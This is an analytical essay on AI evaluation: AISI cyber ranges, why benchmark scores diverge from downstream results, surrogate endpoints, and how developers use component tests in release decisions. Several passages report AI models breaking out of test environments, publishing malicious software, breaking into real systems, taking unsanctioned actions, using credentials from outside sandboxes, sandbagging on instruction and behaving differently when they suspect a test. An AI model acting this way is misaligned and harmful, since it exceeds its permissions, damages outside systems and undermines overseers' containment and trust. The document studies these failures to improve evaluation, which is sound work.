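In late 2025, models did much better on the individual exercises than on the ranges. The best models could complete half of the apprentice-level exercises, and one had completed some at expert level. On one range with nine flags, models were increasingly able to find the easiest of the first three, but seldom found the second or third. AISI concluded that leading models still struggled with realistic attacks that require success at several stages.

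That conclusion held for about four months, until AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models an industrial system.

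A newer version of the same model soon completed both ranges, solving "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, although Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had reported AISI's figure as 2 of 10 shortly before.

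Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent, so even the improvement from 3 to 6 could be chance. The average number of completed steps is more informative, because each attempt contributes a number between 0 and 32 instead of a pass or fail.

The isolated exercises overstated what agents could do on a network, as one would expect when errors accumulate over dozens of steps. They then became too easy to distinguish the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest exercises, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth as well once AISI let it use more tokens. The two models' scores were then almost the same, so they couldn't show which model would do better on a harder task.

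The token limit also made the exercises understate ability. AISI uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. Agents on its ranges can use 100 million and were still improving when they reached that limit. In an earlier experiment, two weeks of work on an agent's tools and instructions raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model.

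AISI has also often had to revise its estimates of the trend. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. AISI also found in 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closer to the best models than in 2025, when they had trailed by 6 to 10 months. That finding predates any open model comparable to Mythos Preview.

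### Defended networks and real attacks

AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones because they have no active defenders, the agent starts with network access, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore says its results show that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems, but it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

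Defence can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an attacking agent took over every machine on several simulated networks when nothing opposed it. When a second AI agent defended the same networks, the attacker's success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent. Because defenders can also use better models, progress in AI may raise attackers' success rates more slowly on defended networks than on undefended ones.

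Yet tests of complete attacks can also understate the danger. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Around the same time, AISI was finding low success rates on its ranges. Both findings can be true because an agent on a range has to get through every stage alone, while real attackers can step in when an agent gets stuck, try many targets and keep whatever works. A model that fails most of the time on a range may therefore still be useful to attackers.

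Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the sceptics' case, part of which is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks but caused much less alarm when it came out. But we would also expect equal scores if both models were dangerous. AISI's results on the first range support this explanation, since both models completed an attack that no earlier model had.

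### Real systems entered during tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that models had entered real systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are unplanned evidence of what agents can do outside a simulation. OpenAI reported on July 21 that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

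Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a fuller account published in September, added a fourth incident. The four incidents involved four Claude models and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. According to the instructions, the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in such tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then gained access to a security company's database.

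In these cases, models broke into real systems that nobody had prepared for a test, working for many hours without a person directing them. This addresses one doubt about the simulated networks, whose designers had put the weaknesses there for an agent to find. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, three months before AISI reported that any model had completed "The Last Ones". The released version of Opus 4.6 completed only half the steps on average. A model that failed to finish a long simulated attack could therefore still be capable of breaking into a real system.

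These incidents don't show how often such attempts succeed, because Anthropic searched for serious cases rather than a representative sample of attempts. The systems may also have been unusually easy to enter. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

Anthropic had described milder recklessness in earlier system cards, but it writes that its pre-release tests of the models' behaviour also gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in these incidents. None of its tests had combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted way to succeed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning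 had been biased towards that belief. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

AISI also had an incident in late July, while testing seven models on two ranges in 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the internet connection was deliberate in this case, so a faulty set-up cannot explain the behaviour. The counts are better evidence of the models' propensity to take unsanctioned actions than of differences in their skill.

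Anthropic has since built a simulation of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the test may not predict what they would do on a real network. In September, however, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

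## Why equal scores lead to unequal results

In each of the seven cases, researchers found components with similar intrinsic scores but very different downstream results. In several cases, they also found conditions under which the score predicted those results well. Much of the difference depends on which errors a component makes, how much those errors harm the downstream task, and whether anything corrects them.

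### What an error costs in use

An error rate only counts errors. Suppose a component makes fᵢ errors of type i, each of which costs cᵢ if it goes uncorrected, and the chance that a later stage or a person repairs it is rᵢ. Then

expected downstream loss = Σ fᵢ × cᵢ × (1 − rᵢ).

Loss here means harm done in use, not a language model's loss on text.

Two components, A and B, might each make 100 errors per 1,000 outputs, but 5 of A's errors are critical and 40 of B's are. If users catch half of all errors and only uncaught critical errors cause failures, A causes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 failures and B causes 40 × 0.5 = 20, or eight times as many. A third component with 150 errors, 5 of them critical, would have a higher error rate than B but cause an eighth as many failures. B's users would have to catch about 94 percent of its critical errors to reduce its failures to A's level.

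A plain error rate is enough to pick the best component if all the candidates make the same mix of errors and the same share of each type gets repaired.

The formula simplifies by adding up errors as if each did separate harm, although two critical errors in one medical note may do no more harm than one. It also leaves out failures that the model's errors don't cause, such as when a user ignores good advice.

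### What makes results diverge

Speech recognition shows most plainly that some errors matter more than others. Wang and colleagues improved a system's understanding of air-travel requests with a language model that got more words wrong. They also mention a University of Avignon system that misinterpreted only 12 percent of sentences despite a word error rate of 38.7 percent. Earlier, in 1998, AT&T researchers added phrases that mattered for routing telephone calls. Word accuracy rose slightly, but understanding improved disproportionately, probably because the few extra words recognized correctly were important for routing.

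The chance of repairing an error varies more in AI agents. A research agent can repeat a failed search, but an agent that has sent a payment may be unable to get it back. Later stages can also hide an error without repairing it, or add new ones. Toma and colleagues found that in 21 percent of their tests, an agent's memory passed and its answer failed, or the reverse. Agreement between the two verdicts was barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.12), and a stronger underlying model did not improve it (0.04).

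A score may also be accurate for inputs or abilities that the application does not involve. Most of the benchmarks that Chiu and colleagues tested gave higher scores to word vectors that reflect topic, but the taggers needed vectors that reflect grammatical role. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) give an example where only the data differed. They trained models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, then measured how easily a classifier could detect gender in the models' internal representations. This intrinsic score tracked a measure of bias in the predictions when they calculated the score on the biographies, but hardly did so when they calculated it on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two workers.

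When a developer fine-tunes or compresses a model after testing it, the error frequencies in the formula describe the original model, not the one in use. Extra pre-training raised OLMo-1B's scores but made it perform worse after fine-tuning, and Kadadekar found compressed models that kept their quality but refused far fewer harmful requests. Retesting the changed model solves this problem only if the test covers the affected behaviour.

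Optimizing against a score also changes how often each kind of error occurs, because a policy in training drifts towards whatever errors its reward model overrates (Goodhart's law). This may be why, of two runs by Lai and colleagues with almost equally accurate reward models, one improved steadily and the other collapsed. A lower bias score can also be hard to interpret. Abdullah X cites a survey of attempts to lower such scores, in which better scores sometimes came with changes in general language ability, so it was unclear what the improvement meant.

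When a person acts on the output, the result depends on that person too. Bean and colleagues tested language models that usually named a relevant medical condition when working alone, but most people using those models did not. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) reviews 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and reports that systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to be reliably useful. The deployments are documented cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how common such failures are.

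Several causes can act at once. For each result, the table lists the cause that seems to explain most of it. The table also includes two comparisons in which the score predicted downstream performance well.

| Study | Intrinsic score | Downstream outcome | Strength of the link | Main cause of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Word error rate | Understanding of requests | Held between recognisers, failed between language models | Unequal cost of errors |
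| Chiu and colleagues | Word-similarity benchmarks | Tagging | −0.98 to 1.00, depending on the benchmark | Mismatch between test and use |
| Du and colleagues | Language-model loss | Task scores without fine-tuning | −0.80 to −0.996 | Little divergence |
| Han and colleagues | Language-model loss | Task scores after fine-tuning | Picked the best setting in one comparison of five | Change after the test |
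| Kadadekar | Quality of replies | Refusal of harmful requests | Quality held but refusals fell in 9 of 45 copies | Change after the test |
| Malik and colleagues | Reward-model benchmark | Best of 16 answers | 0.87 | Little divergence |
| Malik and colleagues | Reward-model benchmark | Policy after PPO | 0.72 for all 17 reward models, −0.72 without the three worst | Mismatch with the policy |
| Lai and colleagues | Reward-model accuracy | Policy after training | Near-equal accuracy, but one policy improved and one collapsed | Optimization against the score |
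| Toma and colleagues | Memory accuracy | Correct answers | 0.55 | Errors hidden or added by later stages |
| Bean and colleagues | Model alone names a relevant condition | User names one | Over 90 percent against under 35 percent | Dependence on the user |

### When the scores predicted well

In the successful predictions, the systems usually differed widely in quality, the test data matched the data in use, the downstream task resembled the test, and nobody trained a model to raise the score. Du and colleagues' checkpoints ranged from barely trained to finished and were all trained on the same text. Best-of-16 sampling closely resembles a reward-model benchmark because in both, the reward model picks one of several answers and the language model isn't trained on the choice.

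*What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent whose memory score predicted its answers almost exactly. Each question depended on one stored fact, and without any memory the answering model got nothing right. With a limited memory, the agent had the necessary fact for 47.3 percent of 300 questions. When the model received the fact directly, it answered 74.7 percent correctly, and nine irrelevant facts lowered this by only one point. Multiplying the two rates gives a forecast of

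0.473 × 0.747 = 0.353,

and the agent in fact answered 36.3 percent correctly.

The multiplication works because each missing fact lowers performance by about the same amount and the model can hardly ever make up for one. The agent that Toma and colleagues tested had to combine facts that changed over time, so its memory could be partly right in many ways. The simple proportion would probably also not hold for a model that could guess a missing fact or look it up elsewhere.

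Combining several intrinsic scores can help predict downstream results. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), researchers had ten "teacher" language models write training data in six languages for smaller "student" models. A simple formula based on several measures of the teachers explained 66 percent of the variation in the students' results on data held out for testing. Each teacher and language had three trials, so near-duplicates could have appeared in both the data used to fit the formula and the data used to test it. The figure may therefore overstate how well the formula would rate a new teacher.

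A score that predicts well across very different systems may still fail among the best few, as the coverage score for search results did.

### Correlations that mislead

Some apparent successes and failures of prediction are artefacts of the comparison. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined results from a 2019 translation competition in which people had rated the systems. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings across 22 systems, but −0.01 when two outliers were removed. The metric had correctly given a low score to an extremely bad system, which made it look reliable for the others.

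An outlier can also make a correlation look weaker. Most metrics overrated one bad Gujarati-to-English translation system, and excluding it raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.83 to 0.97.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues compared each system's human rating s with the median and calculated

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median),

then excluded systems with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. They used medians because an outlier distorts the mean and standard deviation. They also ignored the metric's own scores at this step, since a system on which the metric and people disagree may be evidence of a real fault in the metric.

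Small samples can also make correlations unreliable. For German to English, BLEU agreed perfectly with human judgments on the systems ranked second to fifth, but had a correlation of −1 with them on the top four. With four systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Mathur and colleagues found no consistent decline in the metrics' performance when they compared groups of equal size from the bottom of the ranking to the top, although the competition's organisers had noticed that metrics often did badly on the best systems. Some of the weak correlations among top systems may therefore result from comparing a few closely matched systems, rather than from any special difficulty in judging good translations.

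Noise in the downstream score weakens a correlation too. If R is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same outcome, and the intrinsic score itself is free of noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √R.

A true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.57 if R were 0.5. This matters when the outcome is a clinician's judgement of a single error, an answer graded on a three-point scale, or a few attempts at a simulated cyberattack.

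Pooling can reverse a result, as it did for some of the models in Kadadekar's study. The make-up of the test set can also reverse one. In the occupation experiment, Orgad and Belinkov measured the gap between men and women in precision, the share of the model's predictions of a profession that were right. On the original test set, the correlation between this gap and the share of women in each profession was 0.71. For the same model on test sets with equal numbers of men and women in every profession, the correlation was −0.80 or −0.89. Precision depends partly on how common the right answer is, and over 90 percent of the nurses in the original data, for example, were women.

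Some of the divergence in the seven cases is clearly real because it does not depend on a correlation across a few systems. This is true of the matched edits to voice commands, the lost refusals in Kadadekar's compressed models, and the gap between medical chatbots and their users.

The evidence is less certain for word vectors, which differed in a single setting, and for agent memory, where two histories strongly influence the correlation. The nine decent reward models that Malik and colleagues matched to their policy produced results within 1.2 points of one another, so there was little difference for any score to predict.

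### Whether better scores are the answer

A failed prediction discredits a particular score, so one could argue that researchers should build a better score instead of giving up on intrinsic scores. Some of the best evidence for this argument comes from tests of bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no dependable link between intrinsic scores and bias in applications, and they advised against using the usual association test to measure bias in models. But one of their intrinsic tests measured whether word vectors linked men with mathematics and women with the arts, while the application test concerned occupations.

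In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) removed this mismatch by taking the occupations for the association test from WinoBias. They created 45 sets of word vectors with different amounts of bias, partly by deleting sentences from the training text that fitted or contradicted a stereotype. They trained software to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and compared its accuracy on stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The correlation between bias in the vectors and bias in the software was between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard word lists, and between 0.83 and 0.91 with the matched words.

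The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Katô and Miyao deliberately varied the bias about occupations for the matched test but varied other biases for the standard lists, which probably left less difference in the application for those lists to predict. Matching also failed for hate-speech detectors, where the association test's correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. The researchers suggest that a hateful word does not by itself make a post hate speech, so a test of single words leaves out much of what the detector does. Even where the correlation was high, software built on vectors with an association score of zero did noticeably better on stereotypical sentences.

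Correcting a benchmark's flaws is not enough to make it predictive. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on revised versions with flawed questions removed or reworded. They also gave the models eight tasks that need similar reasoning, such as recognising an indirect request. Three of the four revisions ranked the models much as the originals had, and the revised benchmarks predicted performance on the eight tasks no better than the originals did.

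Each version added useful information about models from an unfamiliar family mainly on a few tasks, such as reasoning about false beliefs. Some task sets were small, with as few as 31 questions, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, rebuilding a test around one application, as Katô and Miyao did, is more likely to improve its predictions for that application than making the questions cleaner, as these revisions tried to do.

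Separating types of error is another promising approach, since the formula requires a frequency for each type. *SkillEval* (2026) rates the written instructions, or "skills", that developers give to AI agents on several measures instead of one overall scale. All five measures that it compared with task results correlated positively with the improvement in agents' success.

How much a better score can help depends on why the original failed to predict results. Weighting errors by severity can help when some matter more than others, and choosing test inputs that resemble those in use can help when the two differ. But checking whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests takes a test of refusals, not a more refined measure of writing quality. If the problem is that people misread good advice, the test needs to include people. Any new score can also lose its value once developers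 optimise for it.

A score proposed as an improvement also needs evidence that it is better. Desai and colleagues write that few, if any, AI benchmarks have had their validity properly established, so agreement between a new benchmark and an old one may only mean that both have the same fault. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a ranking of AI agents by how well it predicts their ranking on new tasks. The easiest version of this test holds back a random part of the same benchmark. A ranking that fails it is of no use for harder predictions, but passing means little because the held-back tasks closely resemble the others.

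### Surrogate measures in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for longer. A trial may measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a change in a blood test, because the outcome that matters, such as survival, takes years to observe. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) calls it a common misunderstanding that a surrogate can validly replace an outcome if the two are strongly associated.

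The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989. Once a patient's surrogate result is known, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the forecast of the outcome. In AI, once a score is known, knowing which component produced it should not improve the forecast of downstream performance. The score fails this test if two components score equally but have reliably different results.

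Even when a surrogate passes, it can improve while the outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a blood marker has no effect on survival in 60 of 100 patients, but each additional point adds three months of life in the other 40. Raising everyone's marker by one point would add 1.2 months on average. But a drug that raised the marker by one point in the 60 and lowered it by one point in the 40 would raise the average marker by 0.2 points and reduce average survival by 1.2 months. Similarly, a change to an AI component could raise its benchmark score but worsen downstream results if it removed many harmless errors and added a few serious ones.

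For this reason, researchers who validate surrogates look at two kinds of association, as *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) explains. The individual-level association shows whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes. The trial-level association shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, and measuring it requires data from many trials. Two groups used this method to assess whether a test for remaining cancer cells could serve as a surrogate in trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The standards for how strong an association must be are still partly arbitrary.

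The equivalent for AI would be to collect many changes to a component and check whether those that raise its intrinsic score most also improve the downstream result most. The answer may depend on the kind of change. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, word error rate would have passed this test when they replaced the recogniser but failed it when they replaced the language model.

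## What a component score can support in a safety decision

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone make a weapon by having them make one, and a realistic hacking test takes days of supervised work. Much of the evidence therefore comes from scores on separate skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. Developers use low scores to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and high scores to argue that it may have one.

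### Ruling a capability out

Suppose a harmful project has three stages, A, B and C, and a model completes them 90, 80 and 5 percent of the time. If all three must succeed, the project cannot succeed more often than its weakest stage, so the limit is 5 percent. If failures at different stages are unrelated, the success rate is

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036.

The low score on C rules out frequent success only under three conditions:

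- C is necessary. If another method avoids it, the success rate could rise to 72 percent.
- No person or tool can supply C. A hired specialist who completes it 90 percent of the time would raise the success rate to 65 percent.
- The testers elicited the model's full ability. If better tools or instructions would raise its score on C to 40 percent, the project would succeed 29 percent of the time.

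Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If a user can tell when C has failed and tries it up to 20 times, with an independent 5 percent chance of success each time, the chance of getting through C is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The whole project then succeeds 46 percent of the time.

### Ruling a capability in

A high score supports a weaker conclusion. If a model completes A 95 percent of the time and nobody has tested B or C, the project's success rate could be anything from 0 to 95 percent. If testers then find that the model completes B 90 percent of the time and C 30 percent, the success rate must lie between 15 and 30 percent, depending on how much the failures overlap. To show danger, a developer needs evidence that the model, its user or the two together can complete every remaining stage. A high score on A matters most if A was the stage where people used to fail.

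A developer's tests can fail to make a strong case that risks are either low or high. Anthropic (2026) described this situation when it explained the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, "so we can no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". But Anthropic did not think these tests made a strong case for high risk either.

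### Component tests in release decisions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. It accepts the risk from a model below every such level because "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This reasoning fails if Google has overlooked a route to harm, or if outsiders elicit greater capabilities from the model than its testers did.

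Google runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds set below the critical levels. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level and may raise the threshold if the model still seems far away. Raising it is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but repeated increases could leave little warning before a model reaches the critical level.

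OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses component tests as evidence both for and against dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI suspects that a main obstacle for novices is learning laboratory skills, so it tests whether models can troubleshoot experiments. It bases the thresholds on experts' scores on the same questions.

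| Skill tested | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, Astra passed only when refusals counted as correct. Without that adjustment, its safety training would have made it look less capable than it might be. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, and noted that laboratory trials might change this conclusion.

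A model is Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could engineer a threat from start to finish without human help. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests of biological design, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. In one test, models predicted how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI argues that this task is "more constrained than an open-ended novel design problem", so a model that does badly on it probably cannot do the harder work.

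That argument is sensible but has gaps. OpenAI admits that these thresholds are hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. The Critical level also concerns help for experts, who could supply some of the design skill the model lacks.

A low score can be misleading, as a design test that OpenAI is retiring shows. Models had to find the protein that binds to a target among five candidates, but they were not told that only one does. Astra scored 0.0 percent, although picking one candidate at random would be right a fifth of the time. The score may therefore depend on how many proteins a model named as well as on its knowledge of biology. Some earlier versions of the model inferred from a label left in the test software that only one protein was correct.

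Anthropic had the opposite problem with Claude Mythos 5.1, which did well on component tests. In the system card, published in September 2026, Anthropic considered whether the model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, a level called CB-2. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 22 percent. It also scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people in a task on designing RNA sequences and predicting their function. Anthropic calls this task a "necessary but insufficient" early indicator of the ability to design new biological sequences.

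Anthropic nevertheless judged the model to be below CB-2, mainly because experts who tried to plan attacks with it found that it rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. In terms of the three-stage project, the model did well on stage A, but Anthropic thought it would fail at B or C.

However, some of Anthropic's own evidence suggests that the model can partly make up for missing expertise. Anthropic had five teams use the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant specialists and three had general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. The task was defensive, though, and nobody carried out the plans.

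An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence. The decision may rest on the judgments of fewer than ten experts. Only three assessed chemical weapons. One gave the model 0 for usefulness, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable expert. The reviewers also estimate that people had two to ten times the resources the model had for the RNA task, so the model's score may be too low. They object that no outside organisation checked the chemical and biological findings.

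The margin also seems to be shrinking. In June, Anthropic called the same decision about Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It again decided against CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed the decision. Without that explanation, outsiders can't check whether a developer applies the same standard to each new model.

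### When models outgrow a test

OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag exercises and another cyber skills test because they became too easy for its newest models. It may drop two of the four laboratory tests in the table for the same reason.

One replacement, ExploitBench, tests whether models can exploit known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent even at its lowest reasoning setting, but OpenAI suspects that the model had learned about some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

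Even on harder tests, solving separate tasks does not show that a model can carry out a complete attack. For example, the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 but none of the seven hardest, and it did not break into any fully hardened target. The seven failures are weak evidence that Astra cannot solve challenges that hard, because a model with a 35 percent chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in 20.

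OpenAI also had Astra attack a hardened operating system and a widely used browser, with experts supervising but giving no advice. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours. It broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release 12 hours later. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, though Irregular's tests alone could have suggested a lower rating.

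Anthropic has stopped using most of its old automated tests of AI research ability because models had overtaken the best human scores. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience with a model and on whether its own research has sped up. It also has a test called CoBench, in which models diagnose problems that its engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent, so a lower score is evidence that a model could not replace them. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so CoBench may not rank similar models correctly.

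Direct measures of research speed can also be hard to interpret. One of Anthropic's criteria for dangerous research automation is a sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times, for a somewhat more capable internal model. He therefore disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold.

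### Tests of capability and tests of behaviour

The scores discussed so far measure capability, or what a model can do at its best. Tests of safe behaviour measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it ignores a restriction that gets in the way of its task. A single success can prove a capability, but one instance of good behaviour is very weak evidence of a tendency. In a note added to the Astra card, OpenAI wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

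A model can become better at escaping containment while misbehaving less often. Astra broke through 10 of 22 software barriers like those OpenAI uses to contain models, compared with 1 of 22 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra. Better behaviour does not always make up for greater ability. For example, an agent that tries to escape half as often but is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt would escape five times as often.

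Rare failures also matter more for behaviour than for capability. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to redirect it with hidden instructions in outside material, up from 96.23 percent for Sol. At Astra's rate, about two in every 1,000 attacks would still succeed.

A model that recognises a test might look safer than it is because it hides an ability, which is called sandbagging, or behaves better than it would in real use. Astra could sandbag undetected when testers told it to, though this doesn't show that it sandbags without being told to. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) recommends test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

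Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in predicting behaviour from test results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox (an isolated test environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. But its output also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than earlier models' output did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

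### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Some tests that developers present as measures of safety may mostly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared scores on common safety benchmarks with general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models. Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

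Suppose each extra point of general ability has usually come with 0.8 points on a safety benchmark. If a new model gains 10 points in ability and 8 on the benchmark, the safety score adds no evidence of better safety methods. If it gains 12 on the benchmark instead, the usual trend doesn't explain the other 4 points.

A safety gain can still be real when the benchmark score correlates strongly with general capability. For example, a model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous advice. Ren and colleagues point out that a weak correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one. The link that Desai and colleagues found between BBQ and reasoning benchmarks suggests that some safety benchmarks still track capability.

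The sandbox test seems to measure something other than general ability. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 on Anthropic's general capability index and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with widely overlapping margins of error, yet the rate of sandbox violations fell from 39 to 21 percent. General ability is unlikely to explain such a large drop, although two closely related models are a small sample.

### What a validation study would need

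Social scientists have long worried about whether tests measure what they claim to measure, a property called construct validity. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply their methods to AI. They distinguish four levels, which for biological risk might be:

1. a broad concept, such as "helps people make biological weapons"
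2. a precise definition, such as an increase in the share of novices who can complete certain laboratory tasks within eight weeks
3. a measuring instrument, such as a set of virology questions
4. the individual measurements, such as a model's mark on each question

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (2024) describes how meaning can change at each level. In this example, the questions may omit manual skill, which the precise definition includes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies of evaluation practice, stresses that results depend on context and are provisional.

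A validation study would first need a claim specific enough for evidence to contradict, such as "models that score below 30 percent on this test do not help novices in the laboratory." "This test measures biological risk" is too vague. The study would then need a measured outcome. For weapons, that outcome has to be a harmless substitute, such as the tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and researchers need to argue separately that the substitute resembles the real danger.

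A study of whether component scores predict outcomes would also need enough models. By a standard calculation, detecting a true correlation of 0.8 between the two takes about 10 models, and detecting one of 0.5 takes about 29. If every model needed a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, which cost $1.9 million, 29 trials would cost about $55 million. Including weaker models would help reach the required number but could inflate the correlation.

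To rule out a capability, a developer would learn more from how often models that score below the threshold have it anyway than from a correlation. Measuring that rate requires many models that score just below the threshold, where mistakes are most likely.

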